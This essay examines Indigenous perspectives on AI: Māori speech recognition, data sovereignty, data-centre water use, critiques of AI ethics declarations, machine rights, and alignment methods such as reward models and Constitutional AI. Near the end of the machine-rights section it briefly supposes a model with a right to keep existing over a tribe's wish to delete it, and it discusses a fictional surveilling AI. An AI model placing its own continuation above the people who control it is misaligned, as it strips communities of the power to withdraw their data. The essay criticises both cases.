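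The team's decision not to release a new speech recognition model shows more of what control achieves. The recognizer had been dropping text when the speaker changed, so the team made an hour of test material from radio news and trained the model on more examples of speaker changes. The error rate improved, but language specialists who read the transcripts found new spelling mistakes. Many speakers in the far north pronounce *wh* as *h*, so *whakarongo*, "to listen", sounds like "hakarongo". Earlier models had spelled such words correctly, but the new one sometimes turned *whakamua*, "forward", into *haka mua*, which Leoni and colleagues call gibberish.

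The team held the model back. The model had also begun to confuse *ko* and *kua*, two words that can open a sentence. The specialists would have accepted that error, because either word could be grammatical, but not a tool that misrepresented the speech of the five tribes it was for. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English had taught the model to link the sound *h* too strongly with the letter. It added about 90 hours of regionally varied Māori speech and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between languages. This fixed the problem, and the error rate fell again.

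A company that looked only at the error rate would have released the worse model. Hiring Māori specialists would have helped only if they had the authority to overrule the engineers, as they did at Te Hiku Media. The evidence comes from Te Hiku Media's own staff, though they describe their failures in unusual detail.

The position paper by the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group lists both Jones and Mahelona as authors, which links them directly to the 2019 workshops. The speech project began in 2018, so it did not come out of the workshops, but the two groups reached similar views on control. Workshop participants wanted authority over hardware and software so that they could trust AI systems to help them carry out their responsibilities.

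Te Hiku Media still relies on outside technology. Its speech recognizer first used a design from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and now uses one from the chip company Nvidia. Communities without a large archive may also find its approach hard to repeat. Papa Reo, a seven-year project, is meant to help by giving smaller Indigenous language communities a platform for building their own tools and keeping their data, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* (2025).

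### Tsosie on health data

Krystal Tsosie, a Diné (Navajo) geneticist at Arizona State University, argued for control over health data at the July 2026 gathering in Montreal. According to BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI*, her main complaint is that companies develop treatments with data from Indigenous communities, then either sell them at prices those communities cannot afford or do not offer them there at all.

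Tsosie said data determine "what the system sees, what it optimizes for, who benefits, and who is harmed". She argued that her communities' data are already in use, so the remaining question is whether the communities govern what the data become. She wants samples and data to stay on ancestral lands, community members to set the research questions, and researchers to design for community benefit from the start.

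Keeping samples at home would give a community bargaining power, though it would not by itself make a drug affordable. A company that needed the samples would have to agree on terms, which could include the drug's price. If the company could find similar samples elsewhere, the community would have less power to bargain, and several communities would do better to negotiate together.

Control can also mean getting data out of an institution. Kukutai describes a Māori-run platform that gave tribes aggregated vaccination rates during the COVID-19 pandemic, which they used to send outreach teams to particular neighbourhoods. The government had collected most of the platform's data, so the tribes needed access to it.

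### Water and energy

A community can keep every recording on its own server and still have a company's data centre taking water from its river. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, and many data centres remove that heat by evaporating water. Evaporating a litre removes roughly two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so a data centre that drew 100 megawatts around the clock and relied only on evaporation would use about 3.5 million litres a day. Closed cooling systems use much less water, but they usually need more electricity, and many power stations use water too.

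These effects depend on where a data centre is built. The same centre could do little harm beside a large, cold lake and serious harm in a dry valley where a tribe already lacks water. An industry-wide average would hide that difference. In *Relation-Oriented AI*, Brown, Whaanga and Lewis object to treating AI systems as separate from the materials and energy that supply them. If they are right, any judgement of whether a model is ethical must include its electricity supply.

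OCAP and CARE govern information, so neither gives a community authority over a water permit. The position paper's guideline on the extended stack covers energy, but it is voluntary. To control infrastructure, a community would need a say in where companies build data centres, which depends on its rights to land and water. A small local server still has an environmental impact, but the people affected can at least decide how large that impact should be.

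### Refusing AI altogether

None of the writers above concludes that Indigenous people should refuse AI altogether, and Te Hiku Media builds AI. The most direct objections in the Montreal work come from Pechawis's dinner guests, whom he does not name. But several named Indigenous authors defend premises that together support refusal.

Te Hiku Media writes that others have exploited Indigenous knowledge for centuries, often without consent, payment or recognition. Whaanga fears that AI will help a few dominant cultures displace the rest. Corey Stover's rule against taking what people cannot soon replace would exclude newly mined metal. If a community has no reason, given this history, to trust AI companies, if it cannot take its knowledge back once a model has been trained on it, and if every new machine damages somebody's land, refusing AI is a reasonable way to avoid a permanent loss. Refusing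 also requires no technical staff, which matters to a community of a few hundred people.

Te Hiku Media itself warns that people who withhold knowledge to protect it may also keep it from their own relatives, and then nobody passes it on. For a language with few speakers, this could do as much damage as misuse. This objection applies to withholding knowledge, but a community can refuse AI and still teach its children by other means.

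The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group replies more broadly in the position paper that automated systems already affect its members' communities, often for the worse, and that others have repeatedly used new technologies against Indigenous people. The members conclude that their peoples should get involved early and build such systems themselves, because "the alternative is to have our worlds designed for us". Taiuru (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Mātauranga Sovereignty*, similarly warns that Indigenous peoples could be colonised again if they have no part in planning, testing and monitoring generative AI.

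This reply is convincing about decisions that a community cannot escape. Members of a tribe that refuses AI will still apply for loans and visit hospitals, and the tribe's refusal will not stop a bank or clinic from using a model on them. But protecting those members depends more on political and legal power than on Indigenous-built software. A tribe could refuse to supply data or buy AI tools and still press for laws on how banks use AI.

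The reply also depends on participation bringing influence. Te Hiku Media gained influence because it held data that others wanted and could build a working system without them. A small community that joins a large company's project as one of a hundred advisers may be credited in the acknowledgements while others still make the design decisions. The reply does not answer the environmental objection either, since an Indigenous-owned data centre also needs power and cooling.

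Michael Running Wolf, the Northern Cheyenne engineer who helped build the position paper's language app, acknowledged at the July gathering that working on AI may look unattractive when large companies have used it to exploit people. He still favours taking part, but told the audience that the aim "isn't to contort ourselves, so that we break ourselves".

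## Rights compared with responsibilities to relatives

In its position paper, the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group (2020) defends a community's right to control its data, but also criticizes the declarations that made human rights and universal values the usual language of AI ethics.

The group writes that most such texts put human flourishing "over all else", and that none challenges the anthropocentrism of Western science and technology. It also objects that they treat cultural values as "secondary phenomena" compared with supposedly universal ones. Its examples include the Montréal Declaration, the Toronto Declaration and guidelines from the engineers' association IEEE. According to the University of Ottawa's *Designing ethical AI through Indigenous centred approaches*, Lewis made the cultural objection more strongly in a talk, arguing that manifestos such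 as the Montréal Declaration protect Western norms and that adopting them "normalizes Indigenous erasure".

Considering only humans and drawing on a single philosophical tradition are separate criticisms, and a text can deserve one without the other. A code written for humans alone could still draw on many cultures, and one that protected every animal could come from a single tradition.

### What the three texts contain

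*The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Dilhac, Abrassart and colleagues, 2018) begins its ten principles with well-being. It requires AI to permit the growth of the well-being of "all sentient beings", meaning all beings that can feel. The declaration therefore considers animals as well as humans. For example, software that raised a farm's profits by crowding its hens would break this principle.

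However, the principle's details mostly concern people. Its five points cover matters such as health, working conditions, stress, and the exercise of mental and physical capacities. Other sentient beings appear only as a limit on individuals, who may pursue their preferences if they do not harm those beings. The principle also leaves out rivers and stones, unless one believes that they feel. Under another principle, developers should minimize damage to ecosystems and biodiversity, but the preamble bases all ten principles on a belief about what human beings seek. The working group is right that the declaration has a human foundation, but it overstates how far the declaration excludes nonhumans.

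The charge that the declaration leaves culture until later is harder to support from its wording. The principle on cultural diversity comes seventh, but according to openparliament.ca, Dilhac, who led the drafting, told Canadian parliamentarians that the drafters did not rank the ten principles. The declaration also asks developers to consider cultural diversity "from the moment algorithms are conceived".

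The charge is stronger when it concerns where the principles came from. More than 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders took part in the consultation, but the ten principles never mention Indigenous peoples. The declaration is available in ten languages, none of them Indigenous to Canada. These omissions are notable because the declaration is named after Montreal, which is across the river from Kahnawà:ke. They fall short of erasure, since a community could still use the principles to defend itself.

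Lewis's best evidence comes from the provisions on data. Dilhac and colleagues want AI research to remain open to all, support open data for training shared algorithms, and believe individuals should be free to donate their personal data to research. A company could quote these provisions against Te Hiku Media's refusal to release its Māori recordings. People who donate their data can also expose relatives who declined to donate. In these cases, the seemingly universal principles of openness and personal choice would weaken a community's control over its data.

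Amnesty International and Access Now published the Toronto Declaration, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, in May 2018. It is entirely about humans, and none of its 59 paragraphs creates a duty toward animals or land. The criticism that it puts humans first is therefore accurate, but minor for a text on discrimination.

The Toronto Declaration also fits the description of universal values, since it calls human rights law a "universally ascribed system of values". But it includes taking part in cultural life among those rights, and lists language and national origin among the prohibited grounds for discrimination. It suggests that governments give affected groups decision-making power over how a system is designed, tested and reviewed. This goes well beyond consultation and comes close to the working group's guideline on partnership with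 communities.

The working group cites the 2017 second version of the IEEE guidelines. We Count's *Ethically Aligned Design*, a short summary of that version, describes its aim as keeping systems human-centric. The 2019 edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* has the same aim and makes human well-being "a primary success criterion". It also calls for engineers to protect the natural environment, on the grounds that humanity depends on it. By contrast, someone who regards a river as a relative would protect it even if nobody needed the water.

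IEEE's drafters name Shinto, Confucian and Ubuntu ethics as traditions worth honouring. Ubuntu is a southern African philosophy in which people become persons through other people. Yet the drafters take their ultimate goal, *eudaimonia* or flourishing, from Aristotle. Other cultures can agree with this goal, but they did not choose it, which is a clear example of what the working group objects to. Elsewhere, however, the drafters tell designers of machines that will take part in a community to first identify that community's norms.

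### The case for rights

Rights and responsibilities overlap more than this dispute suggests. In 1913 the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld pointed out that when one person has a claim against another, the other has a duty. If a loan applicant has a right to a fair decision, the bank has a duty to give her one. But people can also have duties to a being that has no claim on them. In Arista's account, Hawaiians owe respect to taro, though the plant cannot demand it. An ethics of kinship starts with the person who owes the duty, rather than with whoever can make a claim, as a rights-based ethics does.

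A rights approach starts with the person who can complain, which matters most when her relatives have failed her. Under Kahnawà:ke's "marry out, stay out" rules, members who married non-Indigenous people could lose the right to live there. In 2018 the Quebec Superior Court ruled that these rules were discriminatory. The plaintiffs had relatives all around them, but kinship had not protected their place in the community. The Mohawk Council objected that an outside court had no business deciding the matter. This is a serious objection, because Canada itself stripped many Indigenous women of their legal status for marrying out, and did not stop until 1985. A ruling that protects a person's rights against her community can also weaken the community's authority.

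An AI system could produce a similar case. The lineage-based lending that Cordes suggests could disadvantage someone like Lewis, who grew up in an adoptive family. International law forbids discrimination based on birth, so a rejected applicant could challenge the software without first finding a relative to vouch for her.

Rights also apply between strangers. A company in California can build a hiring model that rejects a Crow applicant whom nobody at the company will meet. Its engineers could learn from Indigenous protocol how to begin a relationship with the Crow Nation, but building one takes years, and the company may not want to try. The applicant's right not to face discrimination applies anyway, and it does not depend on her giving anything in return.

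The greatest practical advantage of rights is that courts can enforce them. The Toronto Declaration calls for compensation, sanctions against those responsible and guarantees that the harm will not happen again. It also says companies should look for discriminatory results, act to prevent them, publish what they find, and not use a system if they cannot reduce the risk enough. By contrast, people who live beside a mine could not sue a manufacturer for ignoring Kite's protocol.

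This advantage is smaller in practice than in theory. The declaration is not itself a law, and the treaties it draws on bind governments, while companies have a weaker "responsibility" to respect human rights. Its drafters also admit that people may never learn how a system made a decision about them, and people who do not know that software rejected them will not sue over it.

Kinship can also cover harms that rights miss. A chip supplier could treat every worker and customer fairly and still kill the fish in a stretch of river where nobody lives. It would have wronged a relative without breaking any rule against discrimination. Responsibilities to relatives also continue after a company has met its legal obligations. Kite's makers, for instance, remain responsible for a device after it fails. Courts are better at setting a minimum that everyone must meet, including people who reject the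 idea of kinship.

### Three objections that are easy to confuse

The position paper itself relies on rights in its guideline on data sovereignty and its mention of the "rights of AI entities". This group's criticism of rights-based ethics could therefore be an objection to individualism, universalism or rights as such, and each objection needs a different answer.

The objection that rights are individualistic is the easiest to answer, because groups can hold rights too. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, recognizes the collective rights of Indigenous peoples as well as the individual rights of their members. Article 31 gives peoples the right to control their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. A tribe could use it to object when one member donates a song that belongs to the whole tribe.

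Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, where most of the working group's communities live, voted against the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples and later changed their positions. The declaration is not a treaty, but a 2021 Canadian law requires the federal government to bring its laws into line with it. The declaration weakens any claim that the language of rights must be individualist. The AI declarations were selective, since their drafters could have used this text in their principles and did not.

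Collective rights do not settle disputes between a group and its members. The UN declaration addresses such disputes by requiring Indigenous institutions to respect international human rights standards. This requirement would help the couples in Kahnawà:ke, but it again places an outside standard above the community's own.

The working group's objection to universalism is harder to hold consistently. The group thinks powerful people have often presented their own values as everyone's. That is a reason to ask who wrote a list of universal values, but it does not show that no value is universal. The group itself makes a universal demand when it writes that "all AI systems" should support data sovereignty. Without such demands, it could not criticize a company whose own culture accepts taking Indigenous data.

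The most defensible position is to insist on a few universal rules, including each people's right to self-determination, which Article 3 of the UN declaration protects. This right applies everywhere but does not require everyone to live in the same way. Similarly, under the working group's guidelines, all developers should consult communities and let each community decide what to ask for.

None of the Montreal authors openly objects to rights as such by arguing that moral thinking should never start from what people can claim. The closest they come is the working group's doubt about "ownership" and "property", which concerns only one kind of right. The UN declaration also shows that rights can protect responsibilities. Article 25 recognizes the right of Indigenous peoples to uphold their responsibilities to future generations for their lands and waters, and Article 35 recognizes their right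 to determine the responsibilities of individuals to their communities.

Rights can give a non-human relative legal standing. In 2017 New Zealand recognized the Whanganui River, which the Whanganui tribes regard as an ancestor, as a legal person. Two guardians act for it, one chosen by the tribes and one by the Crown. Lawmakers can therefore choose whether to put humans first when they decide who may hold rights.

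### "Dreams of Kuanoʻo"

In his short story in the position paper, Michael Running Wolf tests how compatible Indigenous sovereignty and individual rights are. The story takes place in a future Hawaiʻi that has regained its independence as a "Queendom". The main character, a retired American marketing executive who was once stationed there with the army, has come back to see the beach and his old bar.

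Every visitor must wear an augmented-reality headset. An assistant called mPal explains the rules, and then an AI called Kuanoʻo takes over. She checks the man's Nevada driving record, his credit history and his "friendliness score", which is only 3.4. Visitors pay 0.001 of a digital coin for every five seconds of English they speak in public. Because Kuanoʻo considers him a civility risk, she doubles his rate.

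English is free of this charge in "free speech zones", but the bars in Waikiki have a ten-hour wait, and entry to a zone costs 0.05 of a coin per day. At the doubled rate, that buys about two minutes of English elsewhere. When he says this is unfair, Kuanoʻo tells him he can call a complaints line. The call costs money, the translation fee still applies, and all the operators speak Hawaiian.

He then loses his temper and insults her. His score drops to 3.32, which may raise the price of his hotel. If it fell below 3.3, the Queendom would deport and fine him. On his way to collect his bag, he has to sit through a history of Hawaiʻi, followed by a test, while Kuanoʻo monitors his brain activity and heart rate. When mPal mentions that the United States annexed the islands, she interrupts to add that the land was stolen. She says that nobody has complained about her interruptions in five years,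 and mPal replies that this is because people are scared of her.

The story is funny, and much of its humour comes from reversing history. In 1896, three years after the overthrow of the Hawaiian monarchy, the new government made English the language of instruction in schools, and generations of Hawaiians grew up without their own language. In the story, an American has to pay to speak English. Running Wolf, who is Northern Cheyenne and does not claim to set out Hawaiian policy, treats Kuanoʻo as more than a joke or a warning. In the commentary that follows, he hopes to inspire people to create her and ends by declaring that she "is within reach". He discusses the speech data and image recognition she would need, but not the scores and fines.

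Kuanoʻo falls far short of the Montréal Declaration's standards. The declaration forbids AI that imposes a way of life through oppressive surveillance, evaluation or incentives, which fairly describes what she does. It also protects people's thoughts and emotions from harmful intrusion. Where time allows, it requires a human to make the final decision on matters that affect a person's life, but in the story a number appears to be enough to deport someone.

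The Toronto Declaration would also condemn her. The fee singles out English, since two Japanese tourists apparently chat in an invented language for free. This looks more like a penalty on the former colonizer's language than protection for Hawaiian. The complaints line is also a poor remedy for someone who cannot speak Hawaiian and is already running out of money.

Kuanoʻo does much better under the working group's guidelines. She is local, enforces Hawaiian protocol, answers to a Hawaiian government and expresses Hawaiian culture. The guideline on accountability puts the community "first and foremost", and the visitor is not a member. The guidelines set no clear limit on what a community may do to a guest. Even a Hawaiian raised in Nevada who speaks only English might pay the same fees on her first visit home, since the story mentions no exemption.

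Kinship still offers grounds for criticizing Kuanoʻo. The ʻawa ceremony at the first workshop was a welcome as well as a reminder of obligations, whereas Kuanoʻo demands respect and gives very little back. Her fees also make protocol a matter of money, so a rich tourist can speak English all week while a poor one has to be silent. These arguments might persuade a host who cares about reciprocity, but they would not help a visitor whose host doesn't.

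The two approaches conflict less if one separates the Queendom's aims from its methods. Countries routinely set conditions for visitors, and the UN declaration supports the right of Indigenous peoples to revive their languages and pass on their histories. It seems reasonable to require a lesson on the overthrow and to make Hawaiian the language of public life. The Queendom could keep both aims and still stop reading visitors' brains, assign an official to review each deportation, and offer free appeals in other languages.

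### Rights for machines

When mPal greets the plane, it also welcomes "registered non-corporal entities" under a UN charter on AI, so some machines in the future Running Wolf imagines have their own legal status. The working group does not explain what rights an AI might hold. Philosophers usually approach this question by choosing a morally relevant property, such as the ability to suffer, and asking whether a machine has it.

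Mark Coeckelbergh argued in 2010 that moral consideration grows out of social relations and depends on how a being appears to people within them. Suppose an old man thanks his care robot every night. On the usual view, he is making a mistake unless the robot can feel something. Coeckelbergh would treat the relationship itself as morally relevant, whatever is happening inside the machine.

In *Robot Rights* (2018), David Gunkel draws on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas to reach a similar position. He argues that people have to respond to others before they know what those others are, and only later form theories about minds. Gunkel also distinguishes whether robots can have rights from whether they should. A legislature could give a robot the right to sue, but that would not show that the decision was wise.

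Companies could exploit both accounts because they control how their machines appear. Dilhac and colleagues warn against AI that creates dependency by imitating human appearance or voice. If a charming manner could give a machine moral standing, manufacturers would have a reason to make their machines charming. Relational accounts and kinship also need to explain why a prisoner whom everyone has forgotten still counts morally, which is easy to explain in terms of human rights.

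Arista and Kite would accept that people can ask how to treat a machine without first proving that it is conscious. They would probably reject the idea that how it appears to an individual user is enough to decide this, since Arista also considers the land and the balance of power, and Kite does not think a stone's inner life depends on anyone noticing it. Pechawis gives some weight to how human or natural an AI seems, which is closer to Coeckelbergh's view.

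The computer scientist Joanna Bryson took the opposite position in a 2010 essay called *Robots Should Be Slaves*. By "slave" she meant a servant that someone owns. She argued that because it is wrong to own persons, people should not build robots that are persons or treat existing robots as persons. People design robots and set their goals, so the makers and owners should remain responsible for what the robots do. She also worried that affection for machines would take time and care that people owe each other.

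Bryson later co-chaired an IEEE committee, and the IEEE's guidelines take a similar view. They place AI under property law and human control, and advise against granting it rights equal to human rights "for the foreseeable future". That wording leaves room for lesser rights, or for a different position later. The Montréal Declaration likewise makes only human beings responsible for decisions that follow an AI's recommendations, but also discourages cruelty toward robots that look like people or animals. It does not explain why, though the reason may be concern about how cruelty affects the people who practise it, which "Making Kin with the Machines" also discusses.

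The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group explicitly rejects Bryson's model. It considers a relationship like that of master and slave the worst result of thinking about AI only as something useful. Yet Bryson and the group agree on more than her title suggests. She also thinks it would be wrong to own a being that deserved better, and her solution is never to build one. Pechawis looks forward to self-aware AIs, but neither he nor the working group answers Bryson's question about whether anyone should create them.

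Her point about responsibility is strong. If a bank's AI counted as a relative with duties of its own, the bank might blame it for an unfair decision. The working group's guidelines create this risk by making AI systems, rather than their developers, accountable to communities. Kekuhi Kealiʻikanakaʻoleohaililani, a participant in the first workshop, suggested a better approach. She asked who was building these machines and said that the builder's faults become part of them, along with the minerals. On her account, kinship would increase the makers' responsibility.

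Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk oppose both Gunkel and Bryson in *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead* (2020). They argue that robots are artefacts through which people act, so neither granting nor denying them rights makes sense. They call the debate a distraction from biased systems, lost privacy and the exploitation of workers, which most harm the people with the least power.

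Birhane shares many premises with the Montreal authors. *Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2021) traces problems in AI to Descartes, as Lewis does, and proposes an ethics based on relationships and on consideration for the people a system harms most. Her work also shows that attention to human welfare can bring change without a theory of what machines deserve. Her audit of Tiny Images, a large collection of pictures for training AI, led to the collection's withdrawal.

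Dignum (2022) also argues for a relational approach in *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, drawing on Ubuntu and feminist philosophy. She describes AI as something people manufacture for a purpose, and says that ethical AI should give people and organizations more responsibility for it. Birhane and Dignum show that a person can believe relationships are fundamental to ethics without counting machines as relatives. The kinship papers therefore need a separate argument for counting machines as relatives, and the arguments they offer still have weaknesses.

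The charge of distraction applies more to some of their work than to the rest. Kite's interest in stones leads her to examine mining and wages, and Arista asks who gains power from AI, so both would agree with Birhane about which harms are urgent. The charge is more damaging to Cordes's shell necklace for AIs if making offerings to machines takes effort away from protecting people from them. Cordes could reply that she also asks developers, in the same essay, to pay the people who provide data.

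The working group's guidelines support both a community's data sovereignty and rights for AI entities, but do not say which takes priority when they conflict. Suppose a tribe withdraws its recordings from a speech model, and the company can remove their influence only by deleting the model. If the model had a right to continue existing, the tribe could lose control of its ancestors' voices. Bryson and Birhane would delete the model without hesitation.

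## Whom AI should serve, and the dispute with alignment

When a tribe wants a speech model deleted and a company wants to keep it, they disagree about whom the model should serve. Most arguments about AI's values involve a similar disagreement, though people rarely state it.

Suppose a young woman from a community of 400 people asks a chatbot whether to take a job in a distant city. Few people her age speak the community's language, and her grandmother expects her to look after the family's fishing place. A chatbot that served its *user* would help her work out what she wants and how to get it. A chatbot that served its *developer* would often give similar advice, because satisfied customers keep paying, but the developer would also gain if she came to rely on the chatbot more than on her family.

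*Humanity* has almost no stake in where she lives, so a chatbot that served humanity would have little to tell her. Humanity works better as the basis for a limit, such as a ban on helping anyone make a biological weapon. Her *community* has a large stake, since it would lose a speaker of its language if she left. A chatbot that served the *community with its land, ancestors and descendants* would also consider the fishing place, the people who handed it down, and the children who will hear the language only if someone stays to speak it.

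The woman can say what she wants and correct the chatbot if it misunderstands, but a living person has to interpret her ancestors' wishes. That person may be an uncle who has his own reasons for wanting her to stay. Companies that claim to serve humanity have a similar problem, because nobody elected them to say what humanity wants.

The Montreal authors mostly hold that AI should serve the community, including its land and generations. In the position paper by the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group, Kite writes that technology companies count directors, shareholders, employees and consumers as stakeholders, while Indigenous communities count their extended circle of relations. Lewis also includes the individual, and told The Good Robot that acting intelligently includes contributing to one's own wellbeing as well as the community's and the territory's.

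The Montreal researchers are less clear about whether AI should also serve people outside Indigenous communities. Lewis told The Eastern Door that he wants AI that is "good for Indigenous communities", while *Abundant intelligences*, by Lewis and colleagues, promises methods that "better serve everybody". Lewis expects to achieve both because he thinks engineers who learn from Indigenous communities will build better systems in general. The methods may benefit everyone, but a particular system can still help one community at another's expense.

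### What the Montreal authors say about alignment

Alignment researchers usually aim at human preferences, values or intentions, according to *Constructive Alignment* (2026). The position paper's standard for ethical design is "aligning with Indigenous perspectives on what it means to live a good life". In both approaches, designers choose a standard and then build a system that meets it, but the approaches differ on what the standard is and who sets it.

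*Abundant intelligences* comes closer still to alignment research. Lewis and colleagues plan systems of several interacting agents, and want humans "in-the-loop" to guide the agents' training and make sure their objectives include human needs and values. The only needs the plan mentions are human, which fits awkwardly with their criticism of putting humans at the centre.

The Montreal texts object to treating AI as a slave, but the claim that alignment is itself a kind of mastery is an inference from them. Cria (2024), writing outside the Montreal group, makes the claim explicitly, saying that talk of alignment sounds like "a master trying to control a slave". Cria compares AI with camels, which arrived with colonial ways of treating animals. The criticism is fair when applied to people who think of AI only as property. But much of alignment is deciding what a system should do, which every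 designer has to do, including Brown when she made her Basque eel refuse to teach at the wrong phase of the moon.

Notes from the first Honolulu workshop contain the entry "AI Safety: Responsibility to put things back". Few alignment researchers would define safety as a duty to restore what one has taken. The notes do not explain the entry, so it is only a hint of how the participants might have approached AI safety.

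### How developers choose a target

Developers often start with human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters pick the better of two answers to the same request. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers in a way that predicts these choices. In the standard version, if answer A scores *a* and B scores *b*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). If 70 of 100 raters prefer A, its score will be about 0.85 higher than B's.

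Developers next train the chatbot to give answers with high scores. A chatbot that only maximized the score would give answer A every time, even though 30 raters disliked it. In practice, developers limit how far this training can change the chatbot, so the effect is less extreme. But the formula doesn't account for who the 30 raters were. They might have been careless, or the only Lakota people in the group. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that a newer method, direct preference optimization, omits the reward model. That method still learns from the same kind of paired choices.

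Developers can also give a model written principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, then uses such principles to judge pairs of answers in place of some human raters. Outsiders can read the list and dispute it, which they can't do with thousands of private ratings. But the company still chooses the principles, and the model has to interpret them, and a principle such as "respect elders" would not help when two elders disagree.

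A third method is to ask the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them, then trained a model on the results. A representative sample of that size would include only about 20 Indigenous people, from many nations. They could propose a principle about duties to rivers, but other participants could easily outvote them. The method would suit the Montreal authors better if one nation used it among its members to guide its own system.

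Consultation also leaves the company in charge. *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023) argues that communities using a closed model, whose inner workings the provider keeps secret, must accept the provider's ideas of right and wrong. It contrasts such models with UlizaLlama, which Jacaranda developed for its maternal health service. A community that can download a model can retrain it without asking permission, but it still needs computers and skilled staff, and the model may keep behaviors from its original training.

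### Whose values models express

*Culture in the Code* (2026) claims that alignment with "human" values often means alignment with Western ones in practice. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, tested a similar claim by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, including one about an eldest child moving abroad. The prompts indicated which of ten countries the user was from, through either their language or a sentence such as "I am from India."

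Two other AI models scored each of the 840 answers from 1, for advice that put the group first, to 5, for advice that put the individual first. Jeripity Venkata then compared the scores with each country's answers to the World Values Survey. The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist, by 0.43 points. The advice was also more deferential than the survey answers when users asked about challenging a manager.

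The models also adapted to countries differently. When the prompt named the country, Claude's advice was more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was more individualist. GPT-5.4 responded mainly to the named country. A company therefore can't assume that translating a chatbot will make its advice more local.

These findings support the charge of Western bias, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its two AI judges agreed only moderately. The study also subtracts a survey score from an advice score, though the two measure different things, such as advice about arranged marriage and a survey question about divorce. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) describes a wider problem with its own tests, which used questionnaires designed for people and mostly English prompts.

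National averages also show almost nothing about Indigenous peoples. None of the ten countries was Canada, Australia or New Zealand, and the American average does not show what Lakota or Coquille people think. A model could match that average exactly and still give poor advice to the young woman with the fishing place.

Matching local opinion is not always desirable either. One of the largest gaps was over women's careers after marriage, with all three models encouraging women to keep working. Closing that gap could mean telling more women to give up their jobs because their neighbours think they should. Jeripity Venkata's evidence about whose values the models express is not enough to decide whose values they should express.

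### Replies from alignment research

Some alignment researchers had already raised the Montreal authors' objections. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel separated a person's instructions from her intentions, preferences, interests and values, and noted that AI could be aligned with any of these. He argued that developers need principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair, not the one true morality. To find such principles, he suggested looking for shared ground such as human rights, asking what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, or combining their views through voting.

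Gabriel's approach addresses much of the working group's complaint about universal values, since it is meant to avoid imposing one tradition on everyone. It addresses less of the complaint about putting humans first, because a river can't accept a principle as fair. Guardians could speak for it, as they do for the Whanganui River, but someone must first decide that the river should be represented.

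Other researchers have tried to make alignment account for disagreement. In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three versions of *pluralistic alignment*, in which a model could present the range of reasonable answers, take on a particular perspective when asked, or give different answers in the same proportions as a population does. With the first version, the young woman would read arguments for leaving and for staying. With the second, she could ask how people who share her grandmother's values would answer. The third is less useful to her because she would receive one answer more or less at random.

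*Position* (2026), a paper for a workshop on pluralistic alignment in Seoul, accepts that averaging people's views already favours some values over others. But it argues that representing more of people's preferences will not help, because even coherent preferences often lead societies toward collapse. It proposes a minimum standard based on what people want from AI when they think it over, such as honesty rather than validation and competence rather than mere reassurance.

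Lewis and colleagues would probably agree that satisfying preferences is a poor goal, but they might still ask whose reflections set the standard. Honesty seems easy to accept everywhere, but competence is harder to define across cultures. Many users would call an assistant incompetent if, like Brown's eel, it knew the answer but refused to give it until the right season.

A system meant to satisfy people's preferences can also change them. *Constructive Alignment* points out that a test of whether users get what they want can't distinguish a system that respects them from one that has shaped their wants. If the young woman talks to a chatbot every night for a year, her wish to leave may partly come from the chatbot. Her family has influenced her too, but she knows them and can guess why they say what they do.

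*Alignment Is Not Enough* goes further, arguing that preference training cannot represent relational duties at all, because a duty can exist without anyone choosing it. It focuses mainly on companion chatbots that create attachment over weeks or months, which comparing two single answers cannot capture. The claim is too strong, because raters could judge a year of conversations instead of one answer, and people can prefer that someone keep a promise. Preference training has more trouble with a duty that nobody involved wants to keep, such as leaving water in a stream during a drought.

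In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed a target for alignment that is closer to the Montreal authors' view. They argued that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A system that advises on water, for example, would follow the standards of a good water steward even when its user wanted something else. The working group could accept most of this, but it would want to count non-humans among those affected and would expect a particular community's protocol to define good stewardship.

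### "Quartet"

Lewis's poem sequence "Quartet" comes with a short description of a different way to make decisions. In it, a Hawaiian boy grows up with three AIs, which he wears as kukui-nut jewellery. Each AI has its own architecture, starting knowledge and way of learning.

AKO-akamai is based on responsibility, family and love of the land. It starts from an assumption of abundance, and its first duty is to preserve that abundance for future generations. Aanissin, which treats past, present and future as a whole, draws on the Blackfoot language, which Leroy Little Bear and Ryan Heavy Head describe as built around events and flow instead of separate objects. Heʻe, named after the octopus, has eight largely independent parts, which exchange suggestions with a centre that does not fully control them.

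When the group faces a decision, Aanissin looks for patterns across time. Heʻe turns them into something AKO-akamai can use, and AKO-akamai suggests an action to the boy. The four talk constantly, and each changes as the others do. AIs built from the same template would gradually diverge because they live with different children.

Lewis's design avoids the problem of a single target by never combining the three points of view into one score. Aanissin could detect a pattern across centuries that AKO-akamai, which works in the present, would miss alone. The group still has a definite purpose. According to the position paper's introduction, it supports Hawaiian flourishing, and its members consider the environment and relations with non-humans when they make decisions. A Blackfoot child would presumably need a different group.

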